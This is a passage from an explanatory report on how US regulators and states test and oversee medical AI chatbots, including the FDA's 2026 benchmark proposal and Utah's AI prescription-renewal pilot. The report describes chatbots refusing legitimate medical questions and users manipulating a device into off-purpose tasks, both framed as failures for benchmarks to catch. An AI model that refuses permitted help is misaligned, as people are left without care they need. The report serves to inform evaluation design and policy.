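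Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have proposed that companies let outside researchers test their chatbots on simulated users in crisis, which could help detect rare failures. Suppose that 1 user in 200 reaches a crisis and the chatbot fails in 1 crisis out of 25, or once per 5,000 users. A trial with 106 users would probably include no crisis. But if the chatbot handled 75 simulated crises without a failure, researchers could rule out a failure rate as high as 1 in 25. They could run those conversations in days without putting anyone at risk.

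The result would be only as good as the simulation. Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, and a relationship that lasts for months is hard to reproduce. Simulations also can't show how a person responds to a bad reply. They are therefore better at showing that a chatbot is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

The committee's chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available general chatbots, so the committee's advice largely did not cover the products in the lawsuits. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate all kinds of generative AI devices.

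### State laws

States have acted faster than the federal government. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide published by an app maker, lists six states with laws on AI therapy. Illinois, Rhode Island and Vermont ban therapy offered through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as a therapist or programming one specifically to provide mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000 per violation. Tennessee bans only the advertising of AI as a qualified mental health professional. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but they must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users tell them. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) leaves out Utah and adds Colorado and Maine.

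The bans depend on who provides the therapy or what the company claims, not on whether the chatbot works. Under the Illinois law, as Moen describes it, a company could not offer a chatbot as stand-alone therapy even if large trials had shown it to be safe and effective. A general chatbot that doesn't claim to provide therapy may escape the ban, even though people use it for therapy.

California's legislature tried to make permission depend on evidence. Its bill, SB 903, would have stopped companies from advertising therapy by companion chatbots, but exempted tools the FDA had authorised. The Senate passed it by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

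Other laws cover how chatbots handle crises, whatever the product is called. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires chatbots to follow safety rules when users show signs of suicidal thoughts and operators to report how they handle these cases, as StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots* explains. Moen counts twelve laws on companion chatbots in eleven states, which require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services. In September 2026, California added independent child safety audits and gave children harmed by violations a right to sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The audits and reports could start to provide the missing data on rates of harm if they count failures as well as describe procedures.

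### How much doubt to accept

The argument for accepting uncertainty is that many people would otherwise get no help. Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety per available provider. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health professionals. For these people, the realistic alternative to a therapy chatbot is often no help at all or a general chatbot with less clinical input. A regulator who demands proof that would require a trial of hundreds of thousands of people may keep the better product from them for years.

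This argument depends on the chatbot working, since an ineffective one could keep people from real treatment, as the diabetes remedy Banbar did. The evidence that chatbots help is moderate for depression and weak for anxiety, and the results for new mothers are discouraging, so need alone can't justify a wide release.

The gravest harm is also permanent and hard to detect. In the earlier example of three release policies, harm of this kind favoured a limited release even when the chance that the tool was harmful was as low as 2 percent. A limited release of a therapy chatbot would be restricted to adults with mild symptoms, with a clinician who knows that they are using it and staff who can intervene. The staff could not keep reading every conversation as use grew, since a million users at Therabot's average of six hours each would produce six million hours of conversation. They would have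 to rely on software to pick out the dangerous messages, so someone would need to test how often it misses a crisis before supervision was reduced.

Some doubt about how much a therapy chatbot helps is acceptable, since a trial can narrow it while people use the product under supervision. Doubt about how it replies to someone who says she wants to die is harder to excuse, because the maker can test that cheaply before release. The same test should apply to general chatbots that many people use for emotional support. If regulators require it only of products sold as therapy, companies can avoid it by not calling their products therapy.

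## The FDA's 2026 proposal for benchmarking generative AI devices

The FDA is considering tests that a medical chatbot could fail by refusing reasonable questions as well as by giving dangerous answers. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper the agency published on 18 August 2026, describes the tests and covers any medical device that includes generative AI. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and it leaves open whether current law would allow the approach.

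Testers usually check medical software on a representative sample of the inputs it will receive. This is difficult with a generative device, because the same question can produce different answers, and the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to the paper, as quoted in Eglovitch (2026), *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Examiners similarly cannot test a medical student on every patient she will meet, so the FDA suggests borrowing from the way doctors qualify. A maker would first run its device through a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, outside real use. The maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to ordinary care, and keep checking the device after release.

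The maker would have to test the finished product, not only the general-purpose model inside it (the *foundation model*). The same model can give different advice in two products, depending on each maker's instructions, the documents the model can search and the filters on its replies.

The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, mentions one exception, UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. According to Innolitics, UpDoc adds conversation to a fixed protocol, so the clearance did not cover an AI doctor that makes its own decisions.

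### The risk grid

The amount of testing would depend on a device's position on a grid that plots how independently it acts against how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four levels of device independence. At the lowest level, a device gives information, such as a risk score for future heart disease, without suggesting an action. At the second level, it directs the user to act, for example with a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. Devices at the third level act under a professional's supervision, for example by prescribing a drug, and those at the highest level act alone.

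The other axis ranks devices that act with similar independence by risk. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust an insulin dose, ranks high, even though the device takes no action itself. Similarly, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

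The FDA would look at what an output leads people to do, regardless of how the maker describes it. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. A conversation can begin with general facts and end with instructions, so testers would have to follow whole conversations. The agency may rank products for patients higher than products for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. It may also rank measurements and laboratory tests higher, because users often can't check the results.

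*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the international standard for managing device risks, under which engineers consider both the probability and the severity of harm. The grid uses independence as a rough substitute for probability, because a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when nobody checks it. Suppose a supervised device is wrong once in 20 uses and its supervisors catch four errors in five, so that one use in 100 harms somebody. An unsupervised device that is wrong once in 1,000 uses would do a tenth as much harm, yet it would sit higher on the grid.

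The grid also has no axis for benefit, so a chatbot for people who have no doctor could occupy the same square as one that saves insured patients a phone call. The grid can help the FDA decide how much testing to require, but reviewers would still have to use the factors in the 2019 guidance, such as how much a device is needed and what alternatives exist, to decide how much uncertainty to accept after the tests.

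Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't say how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them, with worked examples. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design devices to fit the boundaries rather than to address the risk. The legal difference between "wellness" and treatment already has that effect on therapy chatbots.

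The Chamber also objects to ranking products higher merely because patients use them. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a patient's next appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair because a clinician will see the first tool's output before anyone acts on it. But it doesn't justify relaxing the standard for a chatbot that a patient consults alone.

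### What the benchmarks would test

The FDA proposes ten benchmark elements in four groups. The table paraphrases Innolitics' account of them. "Agentic" devices carry out tasks with several steps.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the device sends a worsening patient for care, and whether it sends too few people or too many |
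| Safety | Keeping to its purpose | Whether users can manipulate it into other tasks, and whether it refuses questions it should answer |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, unusual patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and whether the device settles on a diagnosis too early |
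| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, no coercion, no encouragement to overrely on the device |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Whether answers hold up when users rephrase, repeat or reorder what they say |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy |
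| Agentic conduct | Taking action | Safe plans, noticing errors in other software, and human approval before irreversible steps |

Device makers would use only the elements that fit their product. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), they would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance and name the experts who judge the answers.

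A device that tells everyone to go to hospital fails the emergency element, even though it never misses a heart attack. The FDA counts needless referrals as harmful because they can lead to unnecessary treatment, strain hospitals, frighten patients and reduce trust over time. Losing trust can also make patients less safe, because people who have made two needless trips may ignore the chatbot the third time, much as nurses can stop responding to an alarm that rings too often.

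The element on keeping to a device's purpose penalises over-refusal, so testers need legitimate questions that resemble forbidden ones as well as manipulative prompts. For example, a parent might ask how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous because her child has just swallowed some, and a chatbot that suspects self-harm and stops responding would fail to help her.

These rules address one of AI Now's main complaints about red teaming, that it looks only for ways a system can do harm. But a maker could report ten separate results and a hospital could still be unsure which product to buy.

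### Three chatbots and three winners

Suppose three chatbots advise people on whether to go to hospital. Testers run each one through the same 1,000 simulated conversations. The user has an emergency in 100 of these and a minor problem in the other 900.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 99 | 70 | 92 |
| Emergencies told to stay at home | 1 | 30 | 8 |
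| Minor problems given correct advice | 300 | 880 | 800 |
| Minor problems sent to hospital | 350 | 20 | 80 |
| Minor problems refused | 250 | 0 | 20 |
| Correct advice overall | 39.9% | 95.0% | 89.2% |
| Total harm, if a missed emergency counts as 20 needless trips | 620 | 620 | 260 |

A safety team that counts missed emergencies would choose A, while anyone who ranks the chatbots by accuracy would choose B, which is right most often because most users have minor problems. The last row combines the errors, counting each needless trip or refusal as one unit of harm and each missed emergency as 20, so C's total is 8 × 20 + 80 + 20 = 260. By this joint score, C does far less harm than A and B, which tie.

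The weight of 20 is a judgement, but C's win doesn't depend much on it. C has the lowest total at every whole-number weight from 4 to 71, so someone would prefer B only if they thought a missed emergency less serious than 4 needless trips, and A only if they thought it more serious than 71. The result depends more on how refusals are treated. If a refusal did no harm, A would beat C at weights of 39 and above.

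The best choice also depends on how many users have an emergency. Testers need many emergencies to measure how often a chatbot misses one, so a test may include a much larger share of them than real use would. If only 10 in 1,000 real users have an emergency and the error rates stay the same, the totals at a weight of 20 become 662 for A, 82 for B and 126 for C. B is then the best, and C is better only if a missed emergency is worse than 40 needless trips. The same test results could therefore support B for a general health website and C for a telephone line that takes calls from people with worrying symptoms.

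For this reason, a single joint score isn't enough. Makers should also publish the separate error rates, so that buyers can weigh them according to their own patients and their own view of the harms. A regulator could avoid weights by setting minimum standards, such as catching 90 percent of emergencies and mishandling no more than 15 percent of minor problems. Only C would pass, since A mishandles 67 percent of minor problems and B catches only 70 percent of emergencies. Minimum standards are easier to enforce, but the people who set them still have to judge how bad each error is.

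HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, already combines benefit and harm in this way. Physicians wrote marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with points for useful content and deductions for harmful content. A reply's score is its net points as a share of the maximum. This can hide a dangerous error, because points for useful content offset the deduction. For example, if a question carries 30 points, a detailed reply that earns 24 and loses 8 for unsafe advice scores 53 percent, while a brief, safe reply that earns 12 scores 40 percent. A regulator using such a benchmark would want to see the deductions separately.

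Another benchmark from 2025, NOHARM, suggests which errors to look for. It tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and experts judged how harmful or helpful each possible action was. The worst models made potentially severe errors in about a fifth of the cases. Around three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a test that the patient needed. Developers have since released better models, so the rates are out of date, but the finding about omissions still matters for test design. A test that penalised only bad advice would have missed most of the harm, and a model that refused more often would have done no better.

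### From simulated cases to patients

The FDA accepts that a good benchmark result may not carry over to real use. It lists five ways to confirm such a result, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure to the device.

The maker of a triage chatbot could begin with retrospective evaluation, which means running the chatbot on the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. This costs little, but the records contain what a nurse chose to write down, which may be clearer than what a frightened patient types. The next option is shadow deployment, a hidden background test like the one Mass General Brigham ran on Epic's second sepsis model. The maker could then use trained actors as patients, or ask clinicians to judge the chatbot's advice on real cases, either telling them where the advice came from or not. The last option is a prospective study, which follows patients from the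 start and may be a randomised trial like MASAI.

Some devices would not need a prospective study, and the Chamber wants the FDA to give examples of when shadow deployment would be enough. It would be reasonable to rely on shadow deployment when the main uncertainty is about the software rather than the people using it, because shadow deployment can't show how patients respond to advice they never receive.

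Accuracy on simulated cases can therefore overstate a chatbot's value. It is still useful to measure, because it shows whether the software can reach the right conclusion from a given set of facts, and a device that fails on a clear description will probably do worse on a muddled one. But suppose that chatbot C catches 92 percent of emergencies when users describe their symptoms fully. A quarter of real users leave out the decisive symptom, and C then catches only half of their emergencies. Its real detection rate is 0.75 × 92 + 0.25 × 50, or about 82 percent. If a fifth of the people it sends to hospital don't go, only 65 of every 100 people with an emergency arrive there. If 70 would have gone without the chatbot, it has made matters worse despite its high score on simulated cases. Detecting this would require a test with real users and a comparison group.

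As with therapy chatbots, simulation makes rare emergencies easier to test. Suppose the FDA wants to be confident that a chatbot misses no more than 10 percent of emergencies, and it actually misses 8 percent. The maker would need to test it on about 1,700 emergencies to have an 80 percent chance of passing. If 1 user in 100 has an emergency, a prospective study would have to follow about 170,000 users. A sensible maker would use simulation to estimate the rate of dangerous errors and a much smaller study to learn how people respond to the advice. According to Innolitics, the FDA concedes that some of the five methods may have less statistical power than traditional studies, and asks the public how large the samples should be.

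### Which doctors to compare a device with

A pass mark also requires a comparator. The FDA suggests either a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus represents the accepted standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice" (quoted in Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). The agency leaves open whether the clinicians should be generalists or specialists.

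The choice of comparator can decide the result. If the median generalist misses 10 percent of emergencies and the median specialist misses 4 percent, chatbot C, which misses 8 percent, does better than the generalist but worse than the specialist. A panel is stricter still, because if its consensus is the answer key, every disagreement counts as the device's error and the device cannot score better than the panel. Ordinary doctors disagree with panels too, so requiring a device to match the panel in full would set a standard that few practising doctors meet.

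The median clinician is a fairer standard for a device that does a clinician's job, but it has two weaknesses. About half of clinicians do better than the median, so a device that only matched it would give some patients worse care than they get now. Software can also repeat the same mistake on every similar patient, while doctors with the same average error rate tend to make mistakes on different patients. The benchmark element on performance across groups could expose some of these repeated mistakes if testers know which groups to check.

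The FDA suggests judging a tool that assists doctors by how well the doctor and the tool perform together, and an autonomous tool by its performance alone. The most useful comparator depends on what care patients would otherwise have. A device that performs slightly below the median doctor could still help people who can't get an appointment. This is a reason to limit its intended use to those people, because it would be a poor replacement for a doctor whom patients can already see.

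### Leaked questions and AI graders

Foundation models are trained on vast amounts of text, which may include the questions in a public benchmark. A device that answers 80 percent of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 30 percent of the test would score 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86 percent, enough to pass a threshold of 85. The FDA recognises this problem, known as contamination. It also mentions saturation, which occurs when most devices score so well that the test no longer separates them, and the risk that test questions don't resemble real patients' questions.

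A maker can reduce contamination by using new or secret questions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test data and run parts of the assessment. This would also let the FDA compare products on a common test. Even if the questions stay secret, a company that submits many versions and keeps the one with the highest score will gradually fit its product to the test, so whoever runs it would need to limit attempts and replace the questions regularly.

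The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it a confidential file on each foundation model, including the origin of its training data, its known failures and its safeguards. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but would still have to show that their own product was safe and effective. The files could help reviewers detect contamination, although the agency acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

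Someone also has to grade thousands of open-ended answers. Garcia and Sidulova (2025), in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, list benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by another model as the three main approaches, and describe a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale. The FDA would apparently allow an AI grader if it were as independent of the device maker and the model developer as a human expert must be.

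Innolitics, which has pressed for AI graders since 2024, proposes that human reviewers check the grader and accept it if they approve more than 95 percent of its decisions. That is a weak test when dangerous replies are rare. If 100 of 10,000 replies were dangerous, a grader that labeled every reply safe would be right 99 percent of the time. Innolitics also suggests that humans label 1,000 of 10,000 reports and leave the rest to the grader. In this example, a random 1,000 replies would contain only about 10 dangerous ones. Even if the grader caught all 10, it might miss a quarter of dangerous replies overall. It would be better to test the grader on 300 replies that doctors had already judged dangerous. If it caught them all, the testers could rule out a miss rate above about 1 percent for replies of that kind.

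### Whether an exam for doctors suits software

The Chamber objects to the word "competency". It would prefer makers to show how well a device performs specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, without implying that the device has a doctor's general ability. This is reasonable because software's abilities are less even than a doctor's. A doctor who passes a difficult exam can nearly always do simpler things that the exam left out, and has also spent years treating patients under supervision. An early version of ChatGPT achieved a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, according to Digital Health Insights, but it could not have run a clinic safely.

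In practice the two sides are close. The FDA's ten elements are mostly tasks, and makers would choose among them according to the product's intended use. The disagreement is more about how people would interpret a pass. A hospital may trust a device more if it is described as "competent in emergency recognition" than if it is described as having "missed 8 of 100 simulated emergencies", but the second description is more useful.

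Lenz's more basic objection is that the FDA doesn't explain where the pass marks should come from. Device makers normally derive them from the requirements they set at the start of the design process, but the agency hasn't said how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary and whose underlying model may change. Lenz thinks it should have done this before discussing methods of assessment. The FDA could reply that no single pass mark could suit both a product that advises on rashes and one that advises on insulin, and that it published the paper to ask for suggestions. But makers who choose their own pass marks have a strong incentive to choose ones their products can meet. The FDA could limit this by requiring them to justify their marks in advance, based on what patients would do without the product, the relative harm of each kind of error and the expected mix of users.

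Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that hundreds of patients, health care providers and device companies sent the agency their views. RAPS's *GenAI* puts the total above 500. The AMA has called for oversight based on risk, which is compatible with the grid. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

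That is right for the benchmarks, since a small clinic can't run 1,700 simulated emergencies or find out what data a model was trained on. It is less convincing for monitoring after release, since only someone with access to each hospital's patients could have discovered that Epic's second sepsis model needed different alert thresholds at different hospitals. The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which would give providers more of this work.

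## Letting patients use AI before the proof is complete

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring once patients are using the device. The FDA took comments until 19 October. Two programmes already take a similar approach. A federal pilot lets patients use some digital devices that the FDA hasn't authorised, and Utah has let an AI system process prescription renewals, at first with a doctor checking each one.

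### What makers would monitor

Monitoring mainly guards against *drift*, a change in a device's performance over time. Drift can happen even if the maker changes nothing. The company that supplies the underlying model may update it, the patients may become older and sicker, or a laboratory may start reporting a blood test in different units.

Crowell & Moring describe three kinds of monitoring in the FDA's paper. Makers would repeat their benchmark tests at intervals and compare the results with thresholds set in advance. This could reveal that a model update had made the device worse at calculating doses, but not that the patients had changed, because the test questions stay the same. Clinicians would also review samples of real conversations, which could expose bad advice on subjects the benchmark left out. Finally, makers would look for statistical signs of drift. If a chatbot that normally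 refers 28 percent of users to a doctor suddenly refers 20 percent, something has probably changed, and the maker can investigate before it knows whether anyone has been harmed.

The FDA could also approve some updates in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker describes how it intends to modify the device. According to Innolitics, the agency asks whether other AI systems could do part of the monitoring.

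Monitoring needs large samples, just as premarket trials do. Suppose a chatbot has 5,000 conversations a month, clinicians review 100 of them, and an update doubles the share containing dangerous advice from 1 to 2 percent. The clinicians would need to review about 900 conversations for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. At 100 a month, that would take nine months, and the update would cause about 450 additional dangerous conversations in that time. If they reviewed 900 a month, they would probably detect the increase within a month, after about 50 additional dangerous conversations, but the reviews would cost nine times as much.

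Somebody has to pay for those reviews and act on them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomes the FDA's interest because monitoring standards are too loose. She said large academic hospitals check their own AI tools, but it is often unclear who should make sure a tool keeps working, and vendors don't always do so. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates about their own products.

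### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA announced the TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot on 5 December 2025. According to the FDA, participating device makers may ask it to use enforcement discretion, which means not enforcing the requirement for premarket authorisation or the rules that normally govern studies of unauthorised devices. In return, they must collect data on how their devices perform in ordinary use and share it with the agency.

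Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, a law firm's guide to the pilot, sets out who can take part. The maker must be based in the United States, and patients must use the device alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. The device must be for one of four groups of conditions:

- early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes
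- more advanced ones, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease
- chronic muscle and joint pain
- depression or anxiety

The FDA plans to admit up to about ten makers in each group and will consider whether a device could put patients at serious risk.

The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a ten-year payment experiment in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Under ACCESS, clinics receive regular payments that depend on whether patients' health measurably improves, not on how many services the clinics provide. This gives a clinic a financial reason to drop a device that doesn't work.

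But patients who join when their blood pressure is unusually high will often improve anyway. A useless device could therefore appear to work, and the clinic could be paid for it, unless somebody compares its users with similar patients without it.

Patients must give "enhanced consent", which means the clinic tells them that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive some of their data. This is less informative than telling them that nobody has yet shown the device to be safe and effective.

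The rules on leaving the pilot are vague. Makers must propose a date for seeking full authorisation, but Hogan Lovells note that the FDA's notice sets no limit on how long a device can stay in TEMPO. The notice also doesn't explain how the agency would remove a device or what would happen if the data were negative or inconclusive. The FDA has warned that it may want more evidence than the pilot produces, and that taking part is no sign that it will authorise a device.

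On 22 July 2026 the FDA (2026) named the first participant, the glucose-monitor company Dexcom. Its Glucose Health Program combines patients' data with AI analysis and personal guidance. Dexcom intends it to help screen people for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and it may also help people with prediabetes lower their blood sugar.

Companies with generative AI products joined the pilot later. By early September they included Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, and a company called Cadence, according to *美國FDA推試點計畫 加速生成式AI醫療設備上市* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of reporting by the health news site STAT. Limbic's product will be a demanding test of the pilot because somebody will have to review its calls to find out how it responds to suicidal callers.

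### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's programme lets software make a decision that the law reserves for licensed professionals. State and federal rules don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, all the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

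To renew a prescription with Doctronic's AI system, a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national database and asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can ask for a doctor to review it.

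The agreement lists 192 drugs. Some are mild, such as vitamin E and melatonin, but the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can also cause dangerous heart rhythms.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' checks |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
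| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Medical Economics (2026) reports 250 of these checks for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10 percent of cases in phase two, but the signed agreement requires neither.

If doctors checked 250 renewals and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent by the 3/*n* rule, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. If the next 1,000 were also free of errors, the upper bound would fall to 0.24 percent, or 24 errors in 10,000.

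The harm from those errors depends on the drug. Taking an allergy pill for three months unnecessarily does little damage, but the wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. The list has 192 drugs, so 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and doctors could complete phase one without seeing anyone who takes flecainide. Setting a separate number of checks for each of the riskier drugs would make more sense.

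Phase three is much weaker at finding rare errors. Suppose the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and gets 10 of them dangerously wrong. A random 5 percent sample has a 60 percent chance of missing all 10, and a 10 percent sample has a 35 percent chance.

### Utah's results so far

Before the pilot, Doctronic relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. That study tested how the system handled new complaints, so it is weak evidence about renewing a drug someone has taken for years.

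In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The table converts the percentages in Fierce Healthcare's report into cases per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor agreed | 655 |
| – first doctor wanted more information, but a second approved | 43 |
| – neither doctor approved | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
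| – doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| – doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97 percent. The higher figure favors the software because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor accepts it. If the remaining 3 percent were unsuitable, 10,000 unsupervised renewals would include 300 unsuitable ones. Most would probably do little harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a progress report at about three months, rated the risk from reported disagreements no higher than "minor-to-moderate".

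State officials later told the medical board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, according to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. The comparison is sensible, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a patient's new kidney disease, the doctor might approve the renewal too. In a stricter test, independent doctors would interview some of the patients without seeing the AI's decision. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

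The overcautious referrals also make some patients wait for a doctor they don't need. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. As with the sepsis alarm's threshold, there is a tradeoff: this could reduce unnecessary referrals but let through more unsuitable renewals. The earlier checks would then no longer describe the system in use. But the state called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome" in its data sheet, which TechTarget quoted in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

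At three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a doctor had authorised every renewal, so the lack of reports is evidence about the doctor and the software together. The pilot was still in phase one in August.

The state also said at three months that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases, "once safety is further established". So officials could decide whether to let the AI issue renewals by itself without knowing whether it helps patients miss fewer doses. The AI Now Institute warned against separating safety from efficacy in this way. The state could have measured missed doses in phase one without putting any patient at additional risk.

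### The medical board's objection

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service opened. It argued that every refill requires a doctor to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. The American College of Physicians argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

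The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that doctors were still approving every renewal and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This was a good reason not to suspend phase one, in which patients were taking little additional risk. But it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, and the agreement names the benchmarks without setting a passing score for any of them.

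The board may also have been describing better care than many patients receive. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions could be more thorough than usual practice even if they fall short of the board's standard. The pilot can't test this because it has no comparison group.

The state did make changes. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the system should need access to a patient's existing health record. Officials later told the board that they had strengthened the records requirements. They also removed one drug from the list, clarified who is liable for errors, and set up a joint working group with the board.

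### Who gains and who bears the risk

Much of the argument for early release rests on the limits of premarket studies. A study tests one version of a product on one group of patients. By the time the study ends, the maker may be selling another version, as happened in the MASAI breast-screening trial. Other hospitals may also need different settings, as they did with Epic's second sepsis model. Innolitics, a consultancy, adds that a large study can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, and that monitoring gives the FDA more evidence at a lower cost to the maker. Its clients would benefit from early release, but its point about cost is fair.

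Delay also harms patients. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30 percent of the problem. On those figures, a service that removed just 1 percent of that difficulty might prevent about 375 deaths a year. The figures come from a company that sells such a service, and the estimate assumes that the people most at risk would use an app. But it gives regulators a reason to want the question answered soon.

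One objection to early access is that the first patients take the risk while a product is least understood, but much of the benefit goes to later patients and the company. That can be fair if the first patients understand the arrangement, have few alternatives and get closer supervision than later users. It is hard to defend if nobody learns anything from their experience.

Companies may not hear about the harm. Utah requires Doctronic to report any bad outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a serious bleed two months after a renewal will go to a hospital, which has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. If the company hears about one harm in ten, 1,250 patients with no reported harm would rule out only a true rate above about 2.4 percent, ten times the bound that would apply if it heard about every harm.

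Regulators may also be slow to act on evidence against a device. In a comment on the FDA's 2018 draft guidance on uncertainty, the consumer group CSPI pointed out that the agency had itself only ever removed two kinds of device from the market, hair implants and powdered latex gloves. Companies withdrew products voluntarily more often. CSPI concluded that if the FDA relaxed premarket approval, it would have to become more willing to remove products.

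Software is technically easier to withdraw than an implant, since the company can switch it off. But users may have come to depend on it, as hospitals did on Epic's sepsis alerts.

### What happened when drugs took this route

The FDA has made the same exchange with drugs since 1992, when AIDS patients were pressing for faster access to treatment. *Accelerated approval* lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a substitute measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to test whether the benefit is real.

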